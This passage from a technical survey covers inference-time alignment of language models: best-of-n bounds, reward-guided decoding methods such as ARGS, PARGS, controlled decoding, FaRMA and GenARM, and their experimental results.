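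For best-of-n, they prove that the shortfall in mean true reward is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

provided that $n$ is at least of order $C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$. The first term shrinks as more draws make it likelier that a good response is among the candidates. The second term is the cost of overoptimisation. To see where $\sqrt{n}$ comes from, suppose the reward model overrates a fraction $1/n$ of the base model's responses by an amount $a$, enough to put them on top. These errors contribute only $a^2/n$ to the mean squared error, so $\varepsilon = a/\sqrt{n}$. But best-of-n finds one of the overrated responses about 63% of the time, and the loss is then up to $a = \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$.

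With the best choice of $n$, the shortfall is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and Huang and colleagues construct cases in which no value of $n$ does better. The lowest shortfall that any method can guarantee is of order $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants and other factors, an error of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ gives a shortfall of 0.01 with best-of-n, compared with 0.001 for the best possible method. Best-of-n reaches the better rate when the largest ratio between $q$ and the base model, not just the average ratio, is small.

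Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, a measure that grows with the square of the probability ratio. The best distribution under this penalty multiplies each base probability by

$$\max\Big\{0,\; \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\gamma}\Big\}$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty and $\lambda$ is the cutoff that makes the weights average one. The program estimates $\lambda$ from $n$ finished responses. It then goes through a second batch of $n$, accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one that it accepts. The weight is linear in the score and stays below a limit of order $R_{\max}/\gamma$, regardless of $n$. Under tilting at $\beta = 0.1$, by contrast, a response overrated by 1 gains a factor of 22,000, and Huang and colleagues point to earlier work which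 shows that the tilted distribution can miss the optimal rate for every $\beta$.

With the right $\gamma$, the pessimistic method achieves the optimal rate, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as $n$ grows. Actual quality can still fall with $n$ if it starts above the guaranteed level. The right $\gamma$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, and a developer usually knows neither.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a different conclusion by using different measures. Block also co-wrote the earlier paper. They object that reward models learn from comparisons, which reveal the order of responses but not a true numerical reward. Also, doubling every score changes the mean squared error but not which response best-of-n selects. They measure success by the win rate under $r_{\text{true}}$, and the reward model's error by $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$,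 essentially the share of pairs of base responses that $r$ and $r_{\text{true}}$ order differently.

$E_M$ measures distance from the base model as the part of $q$'s probability that exceeds $M$ times the base probability. In the two-token example with $M = 5$, the tilted distribution gives bb a probability of 0.40 and five times the base probability is 0.20, so the excess is 0.20. At $M = 10$ the excess is zero.

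Under these measures, the shortfall of best-of-n in win rate is at most of order $n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ plus the excess $E_n$, up to logarithmic factors. Sriraman and Block prove that no other method with the same access to samples and scores can guarantee a smaller shortfall than best-of-n with the best choice of $n$, again up to a logarithmic factor. This lower bound holds for an idealised base model in which each individual response has probability zero.

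Measuring win rate instead of mean reward matters because a win rate cannot exceed one. In the cases where best-of-n looked poor, rare responses have exceptionally high true reward, so missing them greatly lowers the mean reward. But a response that beats 99% of the base model's outputs has a win rate of 0.99, so a perfect response would add only 0.01.

Best-of-n still overoptimises under this measure. In the example with one overrated response in 10,000, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is only 0.0002, but best-of-10,000 returns a worthless response most of the time. To fix this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing $n$ responses and returning a random one from the top $n/M$, rounded up. With $M = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the program picks from the top 100, and the result is worthless about 1% of the time. As $n$ grows, this rate stays the same, and the output approaches the base model's distribution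 restricted to the best-scoring $1/M$ of responses, which is what rewind-and-repeat produces with a threshold at that level.

They prove that this variant's shortfall is at most of order $E_M + M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + 1/n$. More draws can only lower this bound, and in that sense the variant removes reward hacking. But the term $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ does not shrink with $n$, so a developer who sets $M$ too high still selects for the reward model's mistakes. When the opponent is another language model instead of the base model, the first two terms grow by a factor of the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities, and the last term shrinks more slowly with $n$.

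| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Mean true reward | Win rate under the true reward |
| Reward model's error | Mean squared error | Share of pairs in the wrong order |
| Distance of $q$ from the base model | Average probability ratio | Probability in excess of $M$ times the base |
| Best-of-n with the best $n$ | Not optimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
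| Best-of-n with very large $n$ | Overoptimises | Overoptimises |
| Proposed remedy | Weights linear in the score | Random choice from the top $1/M$ |

The two sets of theorems are compatible. Sriraman and Block prove that the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than their variant in win rate, but also that a small pairwise error gives no guarantee about mean true reward. For tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and both papers find a well-tuned best-of-n optimal. The measures diverge for open-ended tasks, where win rate is the more natural choice if a developer has only comparisons. But win rate counts a loss the same whether the answer is slightly clumsy or dangerous. Where a few bad responses would cause most of the harm, mean true reward is the better measure, and the case against best-of-n with a large $n$ is stronger.

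## Experiments: reward models for finished responses applied to unfinished ones

Unlike best-of-n, reward-guided decoding needs scores for prefixes. The simplest way to get them is to have an ordinary reward model score each prefix as if it were a finished response, which requires no new training. Results vary across experiments, and seem to depend heavily on how much text the program adds between scores.

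### ARGS

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, introduced a widely used version, alignment as reward-guided search. For each new token, the program takes four steps:

1. Run the base model on the prompt and the prefix, and keep the $k$ most probable next tokens.
2. Append each of them to the prefix, and score the $k$ extended prefixes with the reward model.
3. Multiply each score by a weight $w$ and add it to the token's log-probability.
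4. Append the token with the highest total.

The weight $w$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. At $w = 1.5$, a token whose extended prefix scores 1 higher than another's ranks above it unless the other token is more than 4.5 times as probable. A second version samples from a softmax over the $k$ totals instead of taking the highest.

The main experiment used LLaMA-7B and HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the preferred replies, then trained a reward model from the result. The reward model scored the preferred reply higher in 74.6% of validation pairs. With $k = 10$, $w = 1.5$ and at most 128 new tokens, ARGS reached a mean reward of 6.87. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, reached 5.73, and the sampling version of ARGS reached 6.56.

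ARGS used the same reward model to guide its choices and to measure the result. By the last few tokens, the prefix is almost the whole response, so choices made there can raise the final score even if the earlier scores were useless. A comparison on 300 prompts used GPT-4 as a more independent judge. ARGS won or tied in 64% of cases against greedy decoding, but in only 54% against sampling from the most probable tokens. Since ties count in favour of ARGS, the second figure is compatible with no advantage.

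Raising $w$ increased the mean reward up to a point and then lowered it. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours short-term reward over the quality of the whole text. One of their sample outputs fits this explanation. Asked about winter gloves, the steered model recommends leather and then writes sentence after sentence of praise, most with the same opening words, and mentions durability three times. Each sentence might look like an improvement when added, but the whole reply is poor.

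### What training leaves undetermined

Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model's scores for prefixes can take any value without changing its training loss, which is an objection to ARGS in particular. They write the score of a response as a sum of increments, one per token. Training on finished responses determines only the total. If a three-token response has a reward of 2, the increments could be 0, 0 and 2, or 5, −4 and 1. The scores of its two prefixes are then 0 and 0 in the first case, and 5 and 1 in the second.

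In the extreme case, the faulty scorer from the two-token example gives every prefix a score of zero and every finished response its correct score, so with ARGS the reward doesn't affect the choice of any token before the last.

The consequences are worse when the program may end the response at any step. The end-of-sequence token completes the response, so it receives a real score, while every other candidate receives zero. If finished responses score about 3 and $w = 1.5$, the reward multiplies the odds of stopping by about 90. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so a reward model whose finished responses score about −3 could fit the same preference pairs equally well, and it would divide those odds by about 90. This shift in scores would not affect best-of-n.

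Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model on prefixes as well. For each preference pair, they cut both responses to the first $i$ tokens and assume that the opening of the preferred response is also the better opening. The loss for length $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{c,\le i}) - r(x, y_{r,\le i})\big)$$

where $y_{c,\le i}$ and $y_{r,\le i}$ are the openings of the chosen and rejected responses. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefix scores then gives the probability that a response with the first opening beats a response with the second. This probability depends on how the responses in the dataset continue, not on how the base model would continue, so the score is neither the soft value nor the expected reward.

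Their decoding method, PARGS (partial alignment as reward-guided sampling), uses these scores in the same rule as ARGS and samples from the resulting distribution. Rashid and colleagues prove that each next-token distribution is proportional to a ratio of two tilted distributions, one over prefixes of length $i$ and one over prefixes of length $i-1$. In general, no single tilted distribution over finished responses produces all of these next-token distributions. They accept this mismatch because the exact rule requires a sum over all continuations, while the number of steps in PARGS is proportional to the response's length.

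### The comparison with ARGS and best-of-10

Rashid and colleagues tested PARGS on four tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used GPT2-large, which has under a billion parameters, as the base model and built the reward model on DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder. For dialogue on HH-RLHF, a DeBERTa reward model guided Llama-2-7b, a language model about 20 times its size. For UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions, they used Zephyr-7B as the base model and built the reward model on Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters. The fourth task was translation.

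The table gives the mean reward over 100 test samples per task. Rashid and colleagues measured reward with a separate model for finished responses to avoid judging PARGS by its own scorer. Rewards are not comparable across the three columns because their scales differ.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling, no reward | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
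| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | not tested | not tested |

On the summaries, PARGS clearly beat ARGS and came close to PPO. It also beat best-of-10 by a small margin that was statistically significant in a paired test. Standard errors in this column are 0.2 to 0.3.

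On dialogue and UltraFeedback, best-of-10 beat every method that steers a single response, and the gap was about one point on each. In GPT-4's evaluations, best-of-10 also won 53% of dialogue comparisons and 52% of UltraFeedback comparisons against PARGS, which won 36% and 29%. Best-of-n can return only responses that the base model generates, which may be why it had no such lead with the much weaker GPT2-large.

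PARGS's advantage over ARGS is also less certain outside the summaries. The difference was barely significant on UltraFeedback ($p = 0.04$) and not significant on dialogue ($p = 0.46$). In 20 human comparisons on UltraFeedback, PARGS won 45% and tied 50%.

Even on the summaries, the size of the advantage depends on tuning and the amount of prefix data. In a separate test with $k = 10$, increasing the reward weight from 0.5 to 1.5 raised PARGS's mean reward from −0.02 to 3.88, while a weight of 2.5 lowered it to 2.65. Both changes are larger than the 0.79 gap between PARGS and ARGS. When the number of training prefixes equalled the size of the original dataset, PARGS scored 1.64, about the same as ARGS. With 50% more prefixes, it scored 2.32.

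The English-to-German translation test used Gemma-2b as both base model and reward model. Each preference pair ranked a corrected translation above the uncorrected version. The test measured quality with BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Greedy decoding scored 31.7, ARGS 29.4 and greedy PARGS 33.2. The reward model's guidance in ARGS may therefore have made the translations worse, but the error margins are about 3.5 points each, so the order could be due to chance.

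Rashid and colleagues also checked prefix scores directly against human judgement. They took 40 Reddit posts with two human-written summaries each, shortened most of the pairs, and asked two people which summary looked more promising. After removing ties, they compared the answers with the ranking by an ordinary reward model:

| Share of the summary shown | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| 25% | 50% |
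| 50% | 43% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% |

Chance is 50%, so the reward model had no measurable skill on unfinished summaries. However, each percentage is based on at most 20 judgements. Nikulkov's much larger and more reliable measurements also show ordinary reward models performing near chance halfway through a response.

### Scoring segments instead of tokens

The models in these experiments were small even by 2024 standards, and later work has retested ARGS on other models. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) includes it as a baseline, with $k = 25$ and a weight of 0.5 or 1. Other researchers kept the ordinary reward model but used it less often, scoring after longer pieces of new text.

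*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) splits the response into segments where the base model becomes unsure of the next token. The method measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. Earlier work had found that language models tend to be confident within a phrase and uncertain at the start of a new one. For LLaMA-7B, the method starts a new segment when the entropy reaches 3 nats, the entropy of an even choice among about 20 tokens. It also limits segment length, for example to 32 tokens.

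The base model writes one segment, and the reward model scores the whole prefix up to that point. The program accepts the segment with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\left(\frac{r(x, s) - \tau}{\beta}\right)\right\}$$

where $s$ is the extended prefix and $\tau$ is a threshold. At their setting of $\beta = 0.7$, a prefix that scores 1 below the threshold passes 24% of the time. After a rejection, the base model writes the segment again. The threshold starts halfway between the score of the prompt alone and a target score, then rises with length, because longer prefixes receive higher scores on average.

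*TreeBoN* (2024) identifies the assumption behind this method as the idea that a semantically complete prefix with a high reward leads to a finished response with a high reward. Li and colleagues support this assumption with measurements on HH-RLHF. When they used entropy to choose where to cut responses, the reward model ranked the partial responses almost as accurately as finished ones, and the partial scores correlated more strongly with the final score than with the other cutting methods they tried.

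They conclude that an ordinary reward model approximates the expected reward at these cutting points. The evidence doesn't support a claim this strong, since a high correlation shows only that two scores tend to rise and fall together. Their derivation also uses the expected reward where the exact rule requires the soft value.

In their comparison, best-of-n draws 20 responses, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10:

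| Method | LLaMA-7B, reward | LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 | Mistral-7B, reward | Mistral-7B, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.80 | 5.26 | 5.05 | 7.05 |
| Best-of-20 | 7.65 | 5.80 | 7.61 | 7.45 |
| ARGS | 7.85 | 5.82 | 8.85 | 7.57 |
| Cascade reward sampling | 8.30 | 6.28 | 12.49 | 7.65 |

The reward scores come from the same model that guided the decoding, and they overstate the improvement. On Mistral-7B, cascade reward sampling beats best-of-20 by 4.88 points of reward but by only 0.20 points in GPT-4's grades. Its lead in GPT-4's grades is more convincing on LLaMA-7B, at 0.48 points.

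ARGS is about level with best-of-20 here, although it lost clearly to best-of-10 on two of the tasks in Rashid and colleagues' study. Mismatched tokenizers may be one reason for the difference. Li and colleagues found that ARGS produces worse responses when the base model and the reward model don't share a tokenizer, since adding one token for the base model may not add a token for the reward model. Their own pairs of models shared a tokenizer, while the summary, dialogue and UltraFeedback tests paired models from different families, which divide text into tokens differently. Tokenizers can't be the whole explanation, because both models in the translation test were Gemma-2b.

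ARGS also depends heavily on the quality of the reward model. When Li and colleagues replaced the LLaMA-7B reward model with a 3-billion-parameter one, GPT-4's average grade for ARGS fell to 3.49, well below the grade for the base model without guidance. Cascade reward sampling still reached 5.48.

### Correlations between partial and final scores

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) uses block best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of several short continuations. With 32-token blocks, a 128-token response has four blocks. The paper calls its scorers process reward models, but the one for dialogue is a general-purpose DeBERTa model trained on human preferences, so the results are relevant to ordinary reward models.

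One experiment tested how well a reward model's score for a partial response predicts its score for the finished one, using 50 HH-RLHF prompts and responses from LLaMA-3.1-8B. The Pearson correlation was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's $\tau$, which depends only on the order of the scores, rose from 0.42 to 0.84, so the partial scores ordered about 71% of response pairs the same way as the final scores after one block, and 92% after three.

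Blockwise search also beat best-of-30 as a decoding method. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4.1 compared each method's responses with those of the unmodified base model, for eight base models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, best-of-30 won 70.5% of comparisons and blockwise search with 30 candidates per block won 75.4%, for the same number of generated tokens. Giving more candidates to the early blocks, such as 64, 32, 16 and 8, raised the blockwise average to 76.9%, while giving more to the late blocks lowered it to 72.5%.

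The judge was instructed only to pick the less harmful response. A response's opening often decides this, because it shows whether the model refuses or complies, so the task suits a search method that considers more candidates early on. But this method also beat best-of-30 for all eight models in a test of positive film reviews.

A simple model shows why choosing block by block can beat choosing among finished responses. Suppose the final score is the sum of four independent, normally distributed block contributions with equal standard deviations, and the reward model measures each one correctly. Each contribution then has half the standard deviation of the total. The best of 30 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.04 standard deviations above the mean on average, so best-of-30 improves the final score by about 2.04 of its standard deviations. Blockwise search with 30 candidates per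 block gains half as much at each of the four blocks, for a total of about 4.1. It effectively searches all $30^4$ combinations of blocks. If the reward model is unreliable on partial text, this advantage shrinks and can disappear.

### How both findings can hold

The theorem of Rashid and colleagues describes what training permits, but trained networks may still score prefixes sensibly. A network uses the same weights for all texts, and a prefix that ends with a complete sentence can look much like a short finished response. The architecture may also help, since an encoder such as DeBERTa scores even a prefix at its classification token, the position used in training, while a causal reward model scores it at a position that was not used in training.

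The high correlations also come partly from the overlap between the unfinished and finished responses. After three blocks of four, 75% of the final text is already written. In the simple model above, the correlation between the sum of the first $j$ contributions and the total is $\sqrt{j/4}$, which is 0.50 after one block and 0.87 after three. A scorer could therefore reach about 0.51 after the first block by rating the text so far, without predicting the rest. A correlation of 0.97 after the third block means that the score has nearly settled, but by then only one block remains to steer.

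Differences between prompts may raise the correlations further. If a reward model scores every response to one prompt high and every response to another low, partial and final scores will correlate even if the model cannot rank two responses to the same prompt. Decoding only needs rankings within a prompt. Quamar and colleagues don't separate correlation within prompts from correlation between them, whereas Nikulkov's near-chance results came from pairs of responses to the same prompt. The success of blockwise search supports the usefulness of partial scores within a prompt better than the correlations do.

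Ranking blocks is also easier than ranking single tokens. Suppose every token adds an independent amount to the true quality of a response, and the reward model's score contains random noise with a standard deviation ten times that of one token's contribution. If two candidates differ in $m$ tokens, the model ranks them correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sqrt{m}}{10}\right)$$

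The accuracy is 53% for a single token, 66% for a block of 32 tokens and 77% for a finished response of 128 tokens. The same reward model would look almost useless in ARGS, moderately good in blockwise search, and about as accurate on finished responses as the one Khanov and colleagues trained.

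## Experiments: scorers trained on unfinished responses

PARGS has no labels for unfinished text, so it assumes that the better response also had the better opening. Other methods get their labels from other sources, which changes what a prefix score means. The score may describe how human texts with that opening usually turn out, what the base model would probably write next, or the best possible ending. Let $U(s)$ be the learned score of a prefix $s$, whatever the training target.

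### Copying the final label to every prefix

The simplest target is the label of the finished text. Yang and Klein (2021), in *Fudge*, trained a classifier that reads a prefix and predicts whether the finished text will have some attribute $a$, such as formality. During generation, Bayes' rule combines this prediction with the base model's probabilities:

$$P(v \mid s, a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\,P(a \mid s, v)$$

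This is the exact next-token rule for a hard constraint, because the average weight $M(s,v)$ is then the probability that the base model's completion will have the attribute.

Training gives every prefix the final label, even though the first word of a formal letter isn't formal by itself. A scorer that receives only the opening can't distinguish between the texts that share it, so its best prediction is their average label. If 30 of 100 training texts with the same first three words are formal, a score of 0.3 minimizes the squared error. The scorer therefore learns an expectation over its training texts, which matches the base model's expectation only if the base model wrote those texts.

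Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, used numerical labels written by people. For a text of $T$ tokens with label $\hat r$ between 0 and 1, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\big(U(y_{\le t}) - \hat r\big)^2}{T(T+1)/2}$$

The factor $t$ gives more weight to longer prefixes, whose outcome is easier to predict. In a text of 20 tokens, the last ten positions have 74% of the weight. Generation uses the sampling version of ARGS, with $U$ in place of the ordinary reward model's score.

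To reduce toxicity, Deng and Raffel fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on two million online comments with human toxicity ratings, then used it to steer GPT-2 Large. For each prompt, they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and recorded the highest toxicity score from Perspective API, an external classifier. The steered model had the lowest average of any method they compared. It traded off toxicity and fluency better than other decoding methods and about as well as methods that retrain the language model. The results for positive and negative sentiment were similar, although two of the retrained models were trained using the same classifier that was used to evaluate them.

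Toxicity and sentiment are easy properties for a prefix scorer because they are often visible in the words already written, and a 20-token continuation leaves little to predict. A scorer that rated only the text so far might have done almost as well.

### Learning from the base model's completions

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, took the expected reward as the target and compared two ways to learn it. The first applies the label-copying idea to responses $y$ that the base model has written and a reward model has scored:

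$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(U(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x,y)\big)^2, \qquad y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

They call this version CD-FUDGE and prove that, under regularity conditions, gradient descent on this loss reaches a stationary point of the ideal loss, in which the target is the true expected reward. The second version, CD-Q, replaces the final reward with a Bellman target:

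$$\text{target}(s) = \begin{cases} \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\,U(s,v) & \text{if } s \text{ is unfinished} \\ r(s) & \text{if } s \text{ is finished} \end{cases}$$

Each training step treats this target as a fixed number and moves $U(s)$ towards it.

In the two-token example, the expected reward after b is $0.277\beta$. With CD-FUDGE, the target for the prefix b is 0 in nine responses out of ten and $2.77\beta$ in the tenth, so the scorer must learn the average from noisy examples. With CD-Q, the target is exactly $0.277\beta$ once the scores of ba and bb are right, but any error in those scores carries over to b. CD-Q can also learn from responses another model wrote, because the next-token probabilities in the target still come from the base model.

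Mudgal and colleagues used these scores in two ways. Tokenwise control multiplies each token's base probability by $\exp(U(s,v)/\beta)$. Blockwise control uses block best-of-n with $K$ candidates per block. The base model and the scorer were both PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model.

The first test rewarded long responses, because length is easy to measure and the reward contains no errors to exploit. Blockwise CD-Q with 6 candidates per block reached about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. So few candidates can be enough because the selection is repeated for every block. The KL bound for best-of-n applies to each block, and for $K = 6$ it is 0.96 nats. Over three blocks this adds up to 2.88 nats, close to the bound of 2.93 for best-of-50. Mudgal and colleagues say $K$ can be reduced by up to a factor of ten.

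Blockwise CD-FUDGE did much worse on the same task. Its length predictions for finished responses were far noisier than CD-Q's, and Mudgal and colleagues suspect that this is why.

The advantage in $K$ doesn't hold for rewards learned from human preferences. On helpful and harmless dialogue, with a larger PaLM 2 model as judge, tokenwise control was only slightly better than the baselines. Blockwise control with either scorer improved the responses substantially but didn't match best-of-n. Blockwise CD-Q also did worse than best-of-n in a test on summaries.

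A likely cause is that the scorers were less accurate than the reward model whose scores they had learned from, even on finished text. On 1,500 held-out dialogue pairs, the reward model picked the preferred response 70.9% of the time, compared with 62.9% for CD-FUDGE and 63.1% for CD-Q. Best-of-n avoids this loss because it uses the reward model directly. Smaller blocks also generally gave worse results, as expected when a noisy scorer compares candidates that differ in only a few tokens.

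Separate scorers are easy to combine. The dialogue scorer made responses longer as well as better, so Mudgal and colleagues added a negative length score to shorten them. The win rate then fell, which suggests part of the original improvement depended on length. Changing the balance between the two scores required no new training, whereas PPO or DPO would need a new training run for each combination.

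### Scoring a prefix by its best completion

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves that both PARGS and controlled decoding can score an opening higher than one whose best completion is better. For PARGS, suppose the preference data contain three comparisons. The best response beats a mediocre one, and the mediocre one beats two poor responses that open the same way as the best. The opening shared by the best and poor responses has then won one comparison out of three, so PARGS scores it below the mediocre response's opening.

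Suppose that after one opening, the base model writes a response with reward 6 half the time and a response with reward −6 the other half. After another opening, it always writes a response with reward 4. The expected rewards are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding prefers the second opening, even though only the first can lead to the best response.

To correct this, Rashid and colleagues train a scorer, which they call FaRMA, to satisfy

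$$U(s) = \max_v U(s,v)$$

Applying this equation repeatedly up to the end of the response gives each prefix the reward of its best completion. Training alternates between the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on finished pairs and half the squared difference between the equation's two sides on prefixes of preferred responses. To make the maximum practical to compute, the network has one output for every token in the vocabulary, so a single pass scores all possible next tokens. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a prefix of the best response never scores below any other prefix.

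Rashid and colleagues argue that a prefix score should not depend on the base model, because the method is meant to improve that model. The exact next-token rule does depend on it, since it averages over the base model's completions. In the example, the soft value of the first opening is 5.31 at $\beta = 1$, so the exact rule also ranks it above the second opening, with its certain reward of 4. When $\beta$ is above about 3, the exact rule ranks the second opening higher, because reaching the reward of 6 would require too much drift from the base model.

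Now suppose the base model finishes the first opening well only one time in a million. The opening's best completion still has a reward of 6, but the opening's soft value at $\beta = 1$ is −5.8. Even with perfect guidance after that opening, the program would write the good completion only 14% of the time. Scoring by the best completion is therefore correct only as $\beta$ approaches zero. Using the maximum also makes estimation errors worse, because the maximum over tens of thousands of noisy scores tends to be too high, and the recursion passes the excess back to earlier prefixes.

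Experiments compared the methods on Reddit summaries with Llama-3.2-1B and on dialogue with Pythia-2.8B. The table shows the mean reward for 100 summaries and 50 dialogue responses, as scored by a separate reward model for finished responses. Standard errors are between 0.12 and 0.22.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 | 1.24 |
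| ARGS | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| Cascade reward sampling | 1.73 | 1.92 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 1.80 |
| FaRMA, scorer half the size | not tested | 1.41 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 1.73 |
| PPO | 2.05 | 1.92 |

On summaries, FaRMA clearly beat controlled decoding and scored about the same as the trained models. On dialogue, its leads over ARGS and PARGS were within the margin of error, and cascade reward sampling scored slightly higher. But cascade reward sampling's responses to the same dialogue prompt were nearly all alike. ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, averaged 0.86 among ten of them, compared with 0.24 for FaRMA and 0.29 for the base model.

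Controlled decoding was barely better than the base model on either task, which agrees with the weak tokenwise results of Mudgal and colleagues. The comparison left out best-of-n because cascade reward sampling had beaten it in earlier work, so these results can't show whether a better prefix scorer would match best-of-10, which outperformed PARGS.

### Adding up next-token scores

A language model already outputs a number for every next token, and Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *GenARM*, use those numbers as the reward. Their scorer is a second language model $\phi$, and the reward of a response is the sum of its log-probabilities:

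$$r(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training uses finished preference pairs and the usual loss, with the difference between the two sums multiplied by a constant. No prefix needs a label, because the sum divides the reward over the tokens automatically. The rule during generation is

$$\pi(v \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\,\phi(v \mid s)^{1/\beta}$$

Xu and colleagues show that this form is general enough by taking any reward $r$ and subtracting $\log \sum_{y'} \exp r(x,y')$. The result is the logarithm of a probability distribution. The subtracted term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so subtracting it changes neither the preferences nor the tilted distribution.

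This proof covers the scores of finished responses, but the rule during generation normalises at each token, which gives a different distribution in the two-token example. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and $\phi$ has learned the reward perfectly, so it gives bb a probability of 16/19 and each of the other responses 1/19. It then gives a first b a probability of 17/19, and under the rule, b comes first 85% of the time instead of the correct 62.5%. The response bb has probability 0.544 instead of 0.40. The objective $J/\beta$ is 0.346, lower even than the 0.367 from a scorer that returns zero for every unfinished response.

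The error arises because $\phi$ adds up the weights of ba and bb as if they were equally likely to follow b, but the base model writes ba nine times out of ten. The DPO score avoids this error by dividing by the base model's probability at each token, which ties the score to one base model. In practice, $\phi$ starts from a fine-tuned language model and learns from limited data, so this toy calculation is a poor guide to the size of the error in real use.

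The results on dialogue were good. Xu and colleagues used the LLaMA-7B model from the ARGS experiments, 300 prompts and GPT-4 as judge:

| GenARM against | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |
| Cascade reward sampling | 54.7% | 5.2% | 40.1% |
| ARGS | 65.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| Transfer-Q | 66.2% | 5.9% | 27.9% |

Transfer-Q tries ten candidate tokens, continues each for 20 tokens and scores the results with an ordinary reward model. The narrow lead over DPO could be chance, but ARGS lost 71% of its comparisons with DPO. Xu and colleagues observed that ARGS's responses often turned into gibberish as they grew longer.

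*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about rewards of this kind. It compares two types of reward model that can share the same data, loss and underlying language model. An explicit reward model computes the score with a separate linear output, while an implicit one derives it from the language model's token probabilities, as DPO does. The implicit models tended to generalise worse, especially when the test responses were worded differently from the training data, but often also on data of the same kind. The paper's theory and experiments trace this to a heavier reliance on superficial token-level cues.

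Razin and colleagues present evidence against another possible explanation for the problem, that an implicit reward model must be able to write a good response to recognise one. Tasks where checking is easier than writing are therefore not the source of the problem.

GenARM's score is also a sum of token log-probabilities, although without DPO's division by the base model, so it probably has the same weakness. In an illustration by Xu and colleagues that fits this reading, a scorer trained for harmlessness gives high rewards to "respect" and "kind" and low rewards to "ignore" and "cruel". Such associations are useful for choosing the next word, but a harmful answer in polite language could score well. Steering also changes the wording, and strong enough steering may produce text unlike $\phi$'s training data. The GPT-4 comparisons show that GenARM's responses are better on ordinary prompts,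 but they don't test how the scorer ranks unfamiliar wording.

The finding applies less directly to FaRMA. Its network also has an output for every token, but FaRMA scores a finished response using only the output for the end-of-sequence token, which works much like the separate output of an explicit reward model.

### Scores with an estimate of their own reliability

All of these methods treat the score as equally accurate everywhere. In mathematical reasoning, a common way to label a prefix is to sample several completions and use the fraction that reach the correct answer. With 16 completions and a true success rate of 50%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, so two equally promising prefixes can easily get labels of about 0.4 and 0.6.

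Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a process reward model, BetaPRM, to predict a distribution over the success rate instead of a single value. At the end of each step, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which define a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

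For $\mu = 0.75$, this is 0.25 at $\kappa = 2$ and 0.05 at $\kappa = 74$. The main loss is the negative log-probability of the observed count under this distribution. The next table gives the loss for a model that predicts $\mu = 0.75$:

| Correct completions out of 16 | Loss at $\kappa = 2$ | Loss as $\kappa$ grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 10.3 |

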